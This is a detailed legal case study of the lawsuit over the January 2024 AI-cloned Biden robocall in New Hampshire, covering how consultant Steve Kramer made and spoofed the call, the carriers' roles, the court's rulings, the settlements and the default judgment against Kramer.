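# The League of Women Voters lawsuit over the 2024 New Hampshire Biden deepfake robocall

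## The robocall and the lawsuit filed over it, January to May 2024

*League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer* was a federal lawsuit over a deepfake robocall that reached thousands of New Hampshire voters two days before the state's presidential primary on 23 January 2024. The automated call used an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the primary. The three telephone companies that helped deliver the call settled in the spring of 2025. That November, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025) approved a default judgment against Steve Kramer, the political consultant who had ordered the call, because he never answered the lawsuit. The judgment awarded $7,500 to each of three voters and banned Kramer from repeating the conduct. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Kramer had not paid.

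### How Kramer made the call

Biden's name was not on the New Hampshire primary ballot because the Democratic National Committee's calendar conflicted with state law, as the League of Women Voters' *Complaint* (2024) explains in a note. His supporters in the state were asking Democrats to write in his name. A message telling Democrats to skip the primary therefore discouraged write-in votes, the only kind Biden could win there.

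Kramer ran a firm called Get Out the Vote, which sells automated calls, texting and door-to-door work to campaigns. According to the League of Women Voters' *First Amended Complaint* (2024), in September 2023 he sent 300 likely Republican voters in South Carolina a polling call that used an AI version of Senator Lindsey Graham's voice, and later claimed that it drew four times the response of a generic automated voice. That November he asked an acquaintance, Paul Carpenter, whether he could make an AI version of Joe Biden's voice. Carpenter, a travelling magician and freelance web designer, said he could.

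The sources disagree by a day about when Carpenter made the recording. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2024) dates both the script and the recording to 19 January 2024. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services in the United States, obtained the emails, which are better evidence. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer sent the script at 8:57 a.m. on Saturday 20 January, and Carpenter returned two versions of the audio at 10:13 a.m. Carpenter used publicly available software from ElevenLabs, a speech-synthesis company, and by his own account the job took less than 20 minutes and cost $1. Kramer's father sent Carpenter $150 through the payment app Venmo.

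Kramer told investigators that he wrote the script himself and included the word "malarkey" because it is Biden's catchphrase and gets people's attention. The imitation Biden complained that Republicans were trying to draw Democrats and independents into the Republican primary. He told listeners, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election," and said that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump. Voters did not need to save their votes, because people who vote in a primary can still vote in the general election.

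Kramer also spoofed the caller ID, making it show a number that was not his own. He wanted a number with New Hampshire's 603 area code, because people are more likely to answer a local call, and he wanted it to belong to somebody connected with the write-in effort. In federal campaign-finance filings he found Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party and the treasurer of Granite for America, an independent political committee running the write-in campaign. Kramer used her personal cell phone number without her knowledge. Because the account was in her husband's name, some people who received the call saw his name on their phones.

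### The companies between Kramer and the voters

On Friday 19 January, Kramer wrote to Voice Broadcasting Corporation of Arlington, Texas, asking for a Sunday-night robocall of "probably 25k" calls. The company leases dialling equipment and software to campaigns, and Kramer had been a customer since 2010. On Saturday he sent the list of numbers, in a file whose title described Democratic voters from the February 2020 primary, and then the audio. The calls were to start at 6:15 p.m. on Sunday and play to both people and answering machines. On Sunday he supplied Sullivan's number for the caller ID.

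The recording gave people no way to opt out of further calls, so Voice Broadcasting then suggested adding one. With Kramer's agreement, the company added a final sentence, in a different voice, telling listeners to press two or call Sullivan's number to be removed from the list. The League of Women Voters' *Stipulation of Facts* (2024), which all three companies signed for the limited purpose of one motion, states that Voice Broadcasting reviewed and edited the audio before it went out. This suggests that the company knew what was in the message it transmitted. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire drew the same inference in its March *Order* (2025) on the companies' motion to dismiss. According to the League of Women Voters' *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Support of Amended Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), Voice Broadcasting had no legal team, relied on its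 clients to obey the law, and had no procedure for catching AI-generated audio.

Life Corporation, an affiliate of Voice Broadcasting with the same owners and Arlington address, supplied the calling services and equipment that Voice Broadcasting used. Life passed some of the calls to Lingo Telecom, a voice carrier registered to operate in all 50 states. Lingo had a particular duty as the originating provider for those calls, the first carrier in the path to the voter's phone.

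Caller ID is easy to spoof because the calling side supplies the information it displays. To make it more reliable, the FCC requires carriers to use a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The originating carrier attaches a digital signature to the call, along with one of three grades, or attestations, showing how far it can vouch for the displayed number. An A, the highest grade, means that the carrier knows who its customer is and has established that the customer may use that number. Carriers further along the route, including the recipient's, rely on the grade when they judge whether a call is likely to be spoofed, so the system depends on the originating carrier having done the check.

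Lingo gave the calls an A-level attestation, although its customer, Life, had no connection with Sullivan and no right to her number. According to an FCC news release, Lingo made no effort to verify the information. The false attestation made other carriers less likely to flag the calls. In a statement published by the FCC (2024), a commissioner said the danger came from combining a voice that anyone could copy cheaply with a number that a carrier had vouched for. The League of Women Voters also pointed to an earlier warning to Lingo, a November 2023 letter in which a task force of state attorneys general listed 439 suspicious calls that Lingo had transmitted, about a third of them with A-level attestations.

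Sullivan learned of the robocall when people who had received it began calling her. The first call came at about 6:17 p.m., and by eight o'clock she had received ten more from numbers she did not know. When she called one back, a woman said she had received a call from President Biden and wanted Sullivan to take her off the list. Sullivan reported the calls to the state attorney general's office the next morning.

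How many voters got the call is less certain than the headlines suggest, because the court record contains three different figures:

- **About 25,000** is the number of telephone numbers Kramer ordered.
- **9,581** is the number of calls that the FCC found Voice Broadcasting had started by 7:12 p.m., when it placed the last one. The figure comes from Life's answers to an FCC subpoena.
- **13,235** is the number of calls that the plaintiffs said Lingo alone had originated with an A-level attestation. It apparently comes from Lingo's own subpoena response, and the FCC did not verify it.

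The last figure is hard to reconcile with the second, since Lingo is supposed to have handled only part of the traffic. The amended complaint instead alleges 9,851 calls in all, 3,978 of them originated by Lingo. That total is apparently the FCC's number with two digits swapped. The FCC's count is the best supported, but it covers calls placed and doesn't show how many people listened to the end.

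News reports about the call appeared on Monday morning. Kramer texted Carpenter a link to one with the message "Shhhhhhh" and, by Carpenter's account, asked him to delete their emails. In February Carpenter went to NBC News, which named Kramer on the 23rd. Two days later Kramer admitted that he was behind the call and said he had wanted to expose the dangers of AI and push lawmakers to act. Mark Herring, a former attorney general of Virginia who represented the plaintiffs, rejected this explanation in NHPR's *League of Women Voters sues those involved in robocalls*, arguing that the intent was to frighten people out of voting, whatever the motive. Kramer's month of silence and reported request to delete emails are hard to reconcile with a public warning. Another obvious explanation was that he was working for Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden, whose campaign had paid Kramer's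 firm $259,946 in December and January. Kramer said that the campaign did not know what he was doing and that he had acted for nobody else. The plaintiffs did not sue the campaign.

### The plaintiffs and what the call cost them

Five plaintiffs filed the suit on 14 March 2024. Two were organisations, the League of Women Voters of the United States and its New Hampshire affiliate. The national League is a nonpartisan group that registers and informs voters. It has more than 70,000 paying members, and the affiliate has just over 300. The other three plaintiffs were voters who had received the call on their home landlines: Nancy Marashio of New London; James Fieseher, a doctor in Dover; and Patricia Gingrich, who chaired the Democrats in the town of Barrington.

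All three thought the voice sounded like Biden's, but the content gave the call away. Fieseher took it for a genuine campaign call and listened for 15 to 20 seconds before the advice not to vote made him realise it was fake. Marashio and Gingrich also knew enough about elections to find the message absurd. All three voted. They told the court they worried about people with less experience, and the complaint describes one, Gail Huntley, who believed she was hearing the real Biden and at first supposed somebody had taken his words out of context. Huntley was not a plaintiff, however, and the defendants' first argument was based on the amended complaint's failure to name any voter who stayed home because of the call.

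The League's losses were staff time, volunteer hours and expected expenses. After January, the national League moved vote-suppressing robocalls from fairly low in its internal ranking of election threats to the second-highest level. Its staff worked on a new alert for its voter-information site, VOTE411.org, on translating such alerts into Spanish and on training people to track similar calls. The New Hampshire League's president, Elizabeth Tentarelli, spent extra hours by the office phone in case voters called to ask whether they could still vote in November. The state League also expected to spend several hundred dollars adding warnings to its printed leaflets, and a similar amount or more promoting posts on Facebook. These amounts are modest, and the League had not yet spent much of the money when it listed them. The time probably mattered more than the money to the state League, which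 has 300 members and relies on volunteers.

The first complaint named Kramer, Life and Lingo, and alleged that Kramer had hired Life directly. On 24 May the FCC published a notice setting out the emails between Kramer and Voice Broadcasting. On 28 May the plaintiffs amended their complaint to add Voice Broadcasting as a fourth defendant.

### The four claims

The plaintiffs sued under four older laws, none written with cloned voices in mind, and applied each to a different feature of the call.

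The most ambitious claim, and the one most open to argument, was under Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act of 1965. It forbids anyone, whether a public official or not, to "intimidate, threaten, or coerce" a person for voting or trying to vote, or for urging or helping others to vote. It also forbids attempts to do so. The plaintiffs pointed to the words about saving one's vote, which they read as a threat that anyone who took part in the primary would lose the right to vote in November. But Section 11(b) does not mention deception, and the script never said outright that primary voters would be turned away in November. The claim therefore depended on treating a false warning about the consequences of voting as a threat, an argument the court later accepted at an early stage of the case.

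The plaintiffs also relied on the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), which makes it unlawful to "initiate" a call to a home line using an artificial or prerecorded voice without the prior express consent of the person called, except in an emergency or where an exemption applies. None of the three voters had consented. However, one exemption, which covers much ordinary political calling, allows a non-commercial caller to place up to three such calls to a home line in any 30 days if it honours requests to opt out. Federal rules also require a recorded message to identify whoever is responsible for the call at the start, to give that party's telephone number and, where the caller relies on this exemption, to offer a working automated way to opt out. The plaintiffs argued that the defendants had lost the exemption because the sentence added to the end of the message directed people who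 wanted no more calls to Sullivan, who had no list to take them off.

The FCC's *Declaratory Ruling* (2024), released on 8 February, between the call and the lawsuit, confirmed that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the TCPA. This placed them under the Act's existing restrictions on artificial voices, so a caller with consent may still use one. The headline of the agency's announcement (FCC, 2024) went further than the ruling and called AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal. The plaintiffs may not have needed the ruling, because Carpenter's audio was a recording and the Act covers a "prerecorded" voice whether a person or a program produced it.

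The last two claims relied on New Hampshire's robocall laws. RSA 664:14-a requires a prerecorded political message to state, within its first 30 seconds, which candidate or organisation the call is for, who is paying for it and the name of any fiscal agent. Kramer's message contained none of this. RSA 664:14-b forbids knowingly misrepresenting the origin of a call that supports or opposes a candidate, party or ballot measure, or that merely contains information about a candidate or party. The call misrepresented its origin by displaying Sullivan's number and by imitating Biden's voice. These were the plainest of the four claims, at least against Kramer, because they did not depend on what counts as a threat.

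### What the plaintiffs asked for

The plaintiffs wanted a declaration that the defendants had broken all four laws, and permanent court orders, most of them nationwide, that would:

- bar all four defendants from making or distributing AI-generated robocalls that impersonate anyone without that person's prior written consent;
- bar them from sending spoofed calls, texts or other messages without the same kind of consent;
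- bar them from sending mass communications that break any state or federal law or serve an unlawful purpose;
- make Voice Broadcasting and Life check that clients have the right to the numbers they display, and adopt procedures for detecting unlawful voice cloning;
- make Lingo improve its caller ID attestation and its checks on customers.

They also sought $500 for each violation of the TCPA and $1,000 for each violation of either New Hampshire law. Alleging that the defendants had acted knowingly, they asked the court to triple those amounts and to add punitive damages and legal fees. The complaint did not specify an amount for the Section 11(b) claim.

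## The fight over whether the case could go ahead, June 2024 to March 2025

In late June 2024 Voice Broadcasting and Life asked Judge Steven McAuliffe of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire to dismiss the case. Lingo filed its own request, calling itself a victim of the scheme and not a participant, according to Law360's *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire et al v. Kramer* (2024). Kramer failed to answer the complaint, and the court entered a default against him on 29 August 2024. In an order issued on 26 March 2025, McAuliffe denied Voice Broadcasting and Life's request, refusing to dismiss any of the four claims.

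At this stage a judge takes the facts alleged in the complaint as true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiffs' favour and asks whether they support a plausible claim. McAuliffe therefore found only that the plaintiffs had alleged enough to be allowed to try to prove that the companies had broken the law.

### Who had been injured

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which requires a real injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The companies argued that the three voters had suffered no such injury because each had realised the call was fake and had voted anyway. McAuliffe answered that Section 11(b) forbids attempts to intimidate voters as well as successful intimidation. He reasoned that the voters were targets of an unlawful attempt, and that a "clumsy and unsuccessful" attempt neither excused the defendants nor deprived the voters of standing.

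This explains how the defendants could have broken the law better than it explains how they hurt these three voters. The Coolidge Reagan Foundation, a nonprofit that says its purpose is to protect free speech and the integrity of elections, raised this problem although it was not a party to the case. Its *Brief in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Count I* (2024) pointed out that none of the voters said they had felt threatened, and that other courts had held that passing confusion or worry is not an injury. The unwanted call itself is a stronger basis for claiming injury. McAuliffe relied on it for the TCPA claim, citing a Massachusetts federal decision that treats any call that violates the Act as a concrete injury.

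The League's standing was "a much closer call", and it depended on which of two Supreme Court cases the League's own case more resembled. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a fair-housing group called HOME sued a landlord for lying to Black renters about which apartments were vacant. The Court allowed the suit because the lies had made it harder for HOME to provide its counselling service for people looking for homes. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), medical associations opposed to abortion sued the Food and Drug Administration for relaxing its rules on the abortion drug mifepristone. They said the agency had forced them to spend time and money on studies, petitions and public education. The Court held that they lacked standing because an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing", and it called *Havens* "an unusual case".

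Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc considered the League's standing in September 2024, when she advised McAuliffe on a separate request, and likened the League to the medical associations. In her view, money spent countering a defendant's conduct did not count toward standing, and the League had not shown interference with its mission. The League replied in *Plaintiffs' Objections to Magistrate Judge's Report and Recommendation* (2024) that the robocall had pulled staff and volunteers away from registering voters, its main work before a general election.

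McAuliffe sided with the League. He reasoned that the medical associations had been fighting a government policy they disliked, while the League was suing private parties over unlawful conduct. The robocall had also interfered with the League's work, which includes combating voter suppression and advising people on where and how to vote.

The case differs from *Havens* in that the landlord there lied to HOME's own employees, whereas nobody sent the robocall to the League. As the Foundation argued, if fighting voter suppression is part of the League's core work, an act of suppression gives it more of its ordinary work to do. The Foundation added that the League would keep preparing for AI robocalls whoever won the case. Still, advising voters is harder when a copy of the president's voice has just told them something false. In a second order the next day, McAuliffe wrote that the complaint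 "plausibly (if barely)" alleged enough for standing, referring to both the League and the voters. The lawsuit did not depend on the League's standing, however, because a claim can proceed if one plaintiff has standing.

### Whether a false message can be a threat

Voice Broadcasting and Life argued that the call was "not intimidating, coercive, or threatening on its face" and was at most misinformation. They also denied knowing its content, though the opt-out line that Voice Broadcasting had added weakened that defence. McAuliffe looked to a New York case over another election robocall, *National Coalition on Black Civic Participation v. Wohl*, to decide what counts as intimidation.

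In his *Decision and Order* (2020), Victor Marrero, the judge in that case, described about 85,000 calls that two political operatives, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, began sending in August 2020. The calls targeted areas with large Black populations, such as Detroit. In the recording, a woman warned that voting by mail would put people's details in a database that police would use to pursue old warrants and credit card companies would use to collect debts. She added that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention wanted the records for mandatory vaccinations. Marrero found these claims false. One plaintiff, Gene Steinberg, had an old criminal conviction and found the call traumatic. He and another plaintiff had planned to vote by mail because they feared catching COVID-19, but they dropped those plans.

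Under Marrero's test, a message is intimidating if a reasonable recipient who knows the context would take it as a threat of injury that tends to deter people from voting. The injury need not be physical, so threats of economic harm, legal action, surveillance or the release of personal information can be enough.

In March 2023 the court ruled that Wohl and Burkman had broken Section 11(b) and other civil rights laws, according to Democracy Docket's *New York National Robocall Voter Intimidation Challenge*. They settled in April 2024, a week before a jury trial on remedies. ABC17 News' *Conservative activists reach $1 million settlement deal with New York AG* reported an agreed judgment of $1 million, while Democracy Docket's *New York Attorney General Announces Settlement With 2020 Robocall Perpetrators* reported that they would have to pay $393,000. According to both, the amount could rise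 to $1.25 million if they failed to pay.

McAuliffe found two threats in Kramer's script. The words "save your vote" implied that anyone who voted in the primary would lose or weaken their November vote. He called this a "legal consequence" of the kind *Wohl* covered. The script also warned that voting on Tuesday would damage Biden's chances of re-election.

The first reading is possible. Telling people to save their vote for November makes little sense unless voting on Tuesday would use it up. NHPR took the call to mean that primary voters could not vote in November, though it may have taken that reading from the complaint, since its report appeared on the day the League sued. But the script also includes the line "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday", which sounds more like an opinion that the primary was pointless. It includes nothing about who would cancel anyone's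 vote, or how. Wohl and Burkman's calls, by contrast, mentioned police and debt collectors, who could plainly harm the people who answered.

The second threat is much weaker. Campaigns constantly warn that voting one way, or voting at all, will help the other side, and a law that treated this as intimidation would cover a great deal of ordinary politics. Kramer's words fit "deceive" better than "threaten". The threat reading was strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss, where the judge had to read the complaint in the plaintiffs' favour, but the plaintiffs could have lost at trial.

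### The free speech objection

The Coolidge Reagan Foundation thought the reading of Section 11(b) that McAuliffe eventually adopted would have dangerous consequences. In its *Response to Plaintiffs' Objections to the Magistrate Judge's Report and Recommendations* (2024), the Foundation said the section was aimed at "preventing racist political violence" and that the plaintiffs were turning it against their opponents' political speech. It argued that people have a right to say an election doesn't matter and to urge others to stay home. It read "save your vote" as advice of this kind, and said courts should not judge political speech by how the least informed listener might misunderstand it.

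It also had an argument from the text of the law. Congress banned certain false statements elsewhere in the same section, which suggests that it did not mean its ban on threats to cover lies. In a 2006 case, *Willingham v. County of Albany*, a federal court had distinguished deception from intimidation, ruling that people who may have tricked absentee voters had not intimidated them.

The Foundation's most awkward point for the plaintiffs was that the League had not sued the Democratic National Committee for calling the primary "meaningless". The committee's rules panel had done so in a letter to the state party on 5 January 2024, which also told the party to educate the public accordingly. New Hampshire's attorney general ordered the committee to stop making such statements. The Foundation also argued that the primary was not an election because it chose no convention delegates. That goes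 too far, because the Voting Rights Act's definition of voting expressly includes primaries.

The League of Women Voters' *Plaintiffs' Response to Amicus Briefs of the Coolidge Reagan Foundation* (2024) answered that the test is how a reasonable voter would understand the call, so finding a harmless interpretation does not defeat the claim. It argued that Biden's voice and Sullivan's number made the message persuasive, whereas the committee's letter was genuine and went to a party chair, not to voters at home. On free speech, the plaintiffs argued, as the Justice Department had in a statement filed in the case in July 2024, that Section 11(b) regulates conduct, not speech. They added that even if it does regulate speech, it is narrow enough to be constitutional because it protects the right to vote.

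In his 2020 order, Marrero concluded that the intimidation the law forbids can be nonviolent, which supports the plaintiffs. He quoted a 1965 House report saying that it "need not be racially motivated". But he also classified Section 11(b) as a content-based restriction on speech, which undercuts the plaintiffs' claim about conduct and means the law must pass the courts' strictest review. He noted that the Supreme Court had not removed constitutional protection from false statements about voting, and had not squarely decided whether threats of nonphysical harm are protected. The free speech question therefore also depends on whether "save your vote" is a threat, which the government has a strong case for banning, or only a lie, which is considerably harder to justify banning.

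McAuliffe did not discuss any of this. According to the plaintiffs, the companies had not argued that applying Section 11(b) to the robocall would violate the First Amendment. He also did not address whether private parties may sue under Section 11(b), which courts disagree about.

### When a calling platform is liable for its client

The TCPA applies to whoever "initiates" an unlawful robocall, but Congress did not define the word. Voice Broadcasting and Life said they had not initiated the calls. In 2013 the FCC had said that initiating a call means taking the steps necessary to physically place it, and that a minor role in the chain of events is generally not enough. Two years later it added that a company can be so involved in placing a call that the law treats the company as having initiated it. The factors include whether the company willfully enabled fraudulent spoofing and whether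 it knowingly let clients use its platform for unlawful purposes.

McAuliffe assumed, without deciding, that neither company had physically initiated the calls, although he noted that the FCC had used the word "initiated" about Voice Broadcasting. The companies could still be liable based on what they knew and how closely they were involved. He cited a 2019 Wisconsin decision that a provider of automatic dialling "cannot blithely sit back and blame his customers" for unlawful calls.

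The opt-out line, Voice Broadcasting's attempt to fix a legal problem, was again the best evidence that the company knew what the recording said. The plaintiffs would have had less evidence against a platform that never listened to its clients' recordings.

The case against Life was weaker. The complaint said that Life provided the services behind Voice Broadcasting's platform and that regulators had cited it over robocalls before, but the allegations in McAuliffe's order do not show that anyone at Life heard this recording. By contrast, the carrier in a Florida case he cited had received about 250 notices of fraudulent calls and continued to connect them. The plaintiffs tried to address this weakness by calling Life an "alter ego" of Voice Broadcasting, in effect the same business. McAuliffe mostly treated the two companies together, which was easier on a motion to dismiss than it would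 have been at trial.

The companies' other defence was that the robocall fell under the exemption for political calls to landlines, and they quoted an FCC consumer guide in support. McAuliffe noted that the guide's next sentence is about AI-generated voices and cites the New Hampshire robocalls. He did not decide whether the robocall qualified as a political call, because it failed the exemption's opt-out condition either way. The opt-out must come within two seconds of identifying the caller, work by voice or key press, add the person's number to a do-not-call list and end the call. A message left on an answering machine must also give a toll-free number that leads to the same system.

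McAuliffe did not discuss the instruction to press two in Kramer's message, but that instruction probably would not have qualified the call for the exemption. It came at the end of a message that never identified the caller, and the message sent people to Sullivan's personal cell phone instead of a toll-free opt-out line.

### Why receiving the call was enough under state law

Both New Hampshire robocall laws let "any person injured" by a violation sue for damages. The companies said nobody had been injured, and relied on *O'Brien v. New Hampshire Democratic Party*, which the state's Supreme Court decided in 2014. O'Brien, a candidate for office, was the subject of a robocall that lacked the required disclosures. He had not received the call and claimed no harm from it. The court ruled that a plaintiff must show a violation, an injury and a causal link between them, because otherwise the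 word "injured" would mean nothing.

The voters had received the unsolicited call at home around dinner time. It hid who was responsible and gave them no working way to stop further calls. The New Hampshire Supreme Court had never said whether receiving such a call is an injury under the robocall laws, so McAuliffe relied on federal TCPA decisions that treat an unwanted call as an invasion of privacy. For support, he cited a main sponsor of the bill that became RSA 664:14-a, who had told legislators in 2003 that robocalls with false caller ID or no opt-out interfered with people's privacy and the quiet enjoyment of their homes. McAuliffe's reading is sensible, but as a federal judge's prediction about state law, it does not bind New Hampshire's courts.

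The League again had a harder time than the three voters showing that it could sue. It had not explained how the call's failure to name a sponsor hurt it. It had a stronger case on the spoofed number, which had confused voters and cost the League money. McAuliffe did not decide whether the League could bring the two claims, because the three voters could bring both.

### The injunction that came too late

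On 26 April 2024, the plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, an order restraining the defendants until the case was decided (League of Women Voters, *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2024). They filed an amended version on 7 June, hoping to protect voters in the November general election. In it, they asked for three of the bans in the complaint, on AI impersonation, spoofing and unlawful mass communications, to take effect immediately and nationwide.

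To get such an order, plaintiffs must show that they will probably win and that they will probably suffer irreparable harm without it, meaning harm that money cannot make good. The court also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. Saint-Marc held a hearing on 31 July, and on 19 September she recommended that McAuliffe deny the request.

In her recommendation at the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, Saint-Marc reasoned that a past injury can support a claim for damages, but an injunction requires a likely future injury. She noted that by September Kramer was under indictment and faced a proposed $6 million fine, Life had stopped working with him, and Lingo had agreed to an FCC compliance plan. New Hampshire had also held a state primary on 10 September, and she knew of no similar calls. Even if the defendants tried again, she added, the three voters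 had shown that they could recognise a fake. Oddly, this reasoning gives voters who are good at spotting deception a weaker claim to protection from it. None of the plaintiffs had been fooled by the robocall.

The League of Women Voters objected that no later payment could make up for the weeks it had lost from registering voters. The League had a precedent in *Wohl*, where Marrero ordered Wohl and Burkman to stop even though they said they planned no more robocalls and a Michigan court had barred them from making any as a condition of bail. But Marrero ruled six days before a presidential election, while both men were still insisting in court that their message was true.

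McAuliffe, of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, denied the injunction on 27 March 2025, almost five months after the election it was meant to protect. He rejected Saint-Marc's view of the League's standing but accepted her other two grounds without adding reasoning of his own. These were that the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm and that their request lacked specific terms.

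Injunctions must be specific because anyone who breaks one can be punished for contempt. Federal rules therefore require the order to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. The plaintiffs' third ban covered any mass communication that did not comply with "all applicable state and federal laws". As the Coolidge Reagan Foundation objected, a calling company could have faced contempt proceedings over any legal violation in any call or text anywhere in the country. The ban on AI impersonation was much more definite, and a request limited to it would have been harder to reject as vague. The plaintiffs had suggested that the court could clarify the terms itself, but McAuliffe did not do so. When the plaintiffs sought a permanent injunction against Kramer, a recommendation from the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire (2025) again rejected their wording but supplied a replacement.

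## The settlements and the judgment against Kramer, March 2025 onward

Lingo left the case on 26 March 2025, the day McAuliffe refused to dismiss the claims against the other two companies. In February, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire had paused the claims against Lingo for two weeks because the two sides were negotiating a settlement. The League of Women Voters and Lingo Telecom's *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025) ended those claims and barred the plaintiffs from bringing them again. Neither side had to pay the other's costs or legal fees.

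The filing contains no other terms. Free Speech For People, a legal group that represented the plaintiffs, mentions "two settlement agreements" with the three companies on its case page. Lingo presumably signed one, but neither that page nor the League's gives its contents, so it is unclear whether Lingo paid anything or promised more than the compliance plan it had already accepted from the FCC. The stipulation also gives the plaintiffs no court order to enforce if Lingo vouches for another spoofed number.

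Lingo's departure also explains why McAuliffe never ruled on whether private parties may sue under Section 11(b). Lingo had argued that they may not, and its request to dismiss the case lapsed when the plaintiffs dropped their claims.

### What Voice Broadcasting and Life agreed to

The other two companies settled in May 2025 through a consent judgment, a settlement that the court enters as its own order. Lawyers for both sides signed it on 9 May. The League of Women Voters' *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens* (2025) dates the approval to 29 May, but McAuliffe's signed copy and Democracy Docket's *New Hampshire Robocall Voter Intimidation Challenge* both give 23 May.

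In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025), the companies acknowledged that the robocall "had the potential to intimidate voters in violation of Section 11(b)". They had earlier argued that the message was not intimidating on its face. The concession was narrow, because they said their former client had orchestrated the call and did not admit that they had broken any law themselves.

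Life Corporation conceded more on its business practices. In its *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), the company had argued that reviewing every message in detail was "inconsistent with its established business model" and would severely restrict its work. A year later, it agreed to have a person listen to the recording for each calling campaign.

Under the compliance plan, a client must sign an attestation for each number it wants to display. Software then checks that the attestation is valid and that the client who signed it is the one using the number. An employee reviews the caller ID and the client's identity, plays the recording, and approves or rejects the campaign. No calls go out from a rejected campaign until the client corrects it. If the review reveals spoofed numbers or an intimidating, threatening or coercive message, the companies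 must cancel the contract without a refund, refuse further work from that client and alert the authorities. They must also staff a compliance team from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. Central time and train it to recognise deceptive messages.

Kramer could probably have got past the attestation by signing a false statement about Kathy Sullivan's number. The software would then have matched his signature to his account. The plan doesn't require anyone to call the number and ask its owner, which would have exposed him immediately. The reviewer must "verify" the caller ID, but the judgment gives no method for doing so. Having to sign a false statement might deter a more cautious client, and the signed statement would be useful evidence afterwards, although Kramer had already left a written record by sending the company Sullivan's number.

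The reviewer would have been a bigger obstacle. Voice Broadcasting reviewed and edited the audio in January 2024 and sent it out anyway, so listening alone would not have been enough, but the company then had no procedure for catching AI-generated audio. A trained employee would have had several warning signs to notice. Two days before a primary, the president was apparently telling his own party's voters to stay home, and the recording named no sponsor. The calls were due to start at 5:15 p.m. Central time, within the hours when the compliance team must now be working.

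The plan would therefore probably have stopped this call, but largely because the script was so strange. A cloned voice giving voters the wrong polling place would be much harder to catch by ear. The complaint asked for procedures to detect unlawful voice cloning, and the judgment relies on training and human review and does not require detection software. The duty to drop a client does not cover messages that are deceptive but not threatening, unless the client has spoofed the number, though a reviewer could still reject such a message.

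If either company breaks these terms, the plaintiffs can ask the court to hold it in contempt. The judgment does not expire, but the companies do not have to report to the court or the plaintiffs, or let an outsider inspect their records, so the plaintiffs might learn of a violation only after voters have received another call. The terms include no payment to the plaintiffs, and each side paid its own legal costs.

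### How Kramer lost without appearing

Kramer knew about the lawsuit by 14 March 2024, the day the plaintiffs filed it, when he telephoned Sullivan and accused her of being behind it, according to the League of Women Voters of New Hampshire's *Plaintiffs' Unassented-to Motion for Entry of Default Against Steve Kramer* (2024). Serving him with the papers took much longer. Process servers tried addresses in New York and Florida and then a house in New Orleans, while Kramer said by phone that he was in Europe until mid-May. In April he told a reporter that he had not seen the lawsuit and that it had no merit. On 13 May he said "Come find me" to a process server after claiming to be in New York.

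Three days later the plaintiffs left the original complaint with Kramer's father in Connecticut, who said his son lived there. When a server returned with the amended complaint in June, the father said his son had moved to Louisiana. On 5 June Kramer's criminal defence lawyer told a New Hampshire judge that his client wanted "his day in court" and would appear in any court in the state that required him. Five days later, Kramer told a process server that he was "not going to get served anything". The plaintiffs finally used a New Hampshire procedure that allows service through the secretary of state, with a copy sent to the defendant's last known address. The copy reached the Connecticut house on 8 July.

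Kramer had 21 days to respond and did not. In *Entry of Default as to Steve Kramer*, dated 29 August 2024, the clerk of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire found that the plaintiffs had served him properly and recorded his failure to answer. Entry of default is the first of two stages, and a judge must still decide what the plaintiffs are entitled to. The clerk postponed a hearing on damages until the court had dealt with the other claims and defendants.

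The plaintiffs asked for a default judgment against Kramer in September 2024. The court refused because the companies were still contesting the same claims. If it had ruled against Kramer then, the robocall could have counted as voter intimidation in his case but not in theirs.

The settlements removed this difficulty, and the plaintiffs asked again for judgment against Kramer. Magistrate Judge Saint-Marc held a hearing on 9 September 2025, which Kramer did not attend. On 17 October she recommended judgment against him on all four claims. He had 14 days to object and again did nothing. McAuliffe approved her recommendation in a brief order, noting that a party who fails to object loses the right to appeal. The order, from the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, is dated and stamped as filed on Thursday 20 November, but Insurance Journal and the League of Women Voters give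 the date as Friday 21 November.

A defendant in default concedes the facts in the complaint, but the court may still check whether those facts show a violation of the law. Saint-Marc assessed each claim in her recommendation for the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire. She found the two state claims straightforward. On the TCPA claim, she reasoned that Kramer was liable even though he had not dialled the numbers himself, because Voice Broadcasting and Life had acted as his agents. His acquittal on criminal charges that June made no difference, because those charges rested on different laws and required stronger proof.

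The Section 11(b) finding is the least secure. Saint-Marc adopted McAuliffe's reading of "save your vote" as a threat, which he had found plausible when he refused to dismiss the case. With Kramer absent, the plaintiffs never had to defend that reading at trial. Saint-Marc also assumed, without deciding, that private parties can sue under the section. Another court would have good reason to give an unopposed judgment little weight on these points, although Caren Short, the League's director of legal and research, called the ruling "a critical precedent".

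### The $22,500 award

The damages came from the TCPA and the New Hampshire robocall laws, so they did not depend on the Section 11(b) finding. Each of the three laws sets a fixed sum, which spared the voters from having to put a price on an unwanted phone call. For each voter, Saint-Marc added:

- $500 under the TCPA;
- $1,000 under RSA 664:14-a, for the missing disclosures;
- $1,000 under RSA 664:14-b, for misrepresenting where the call came from.

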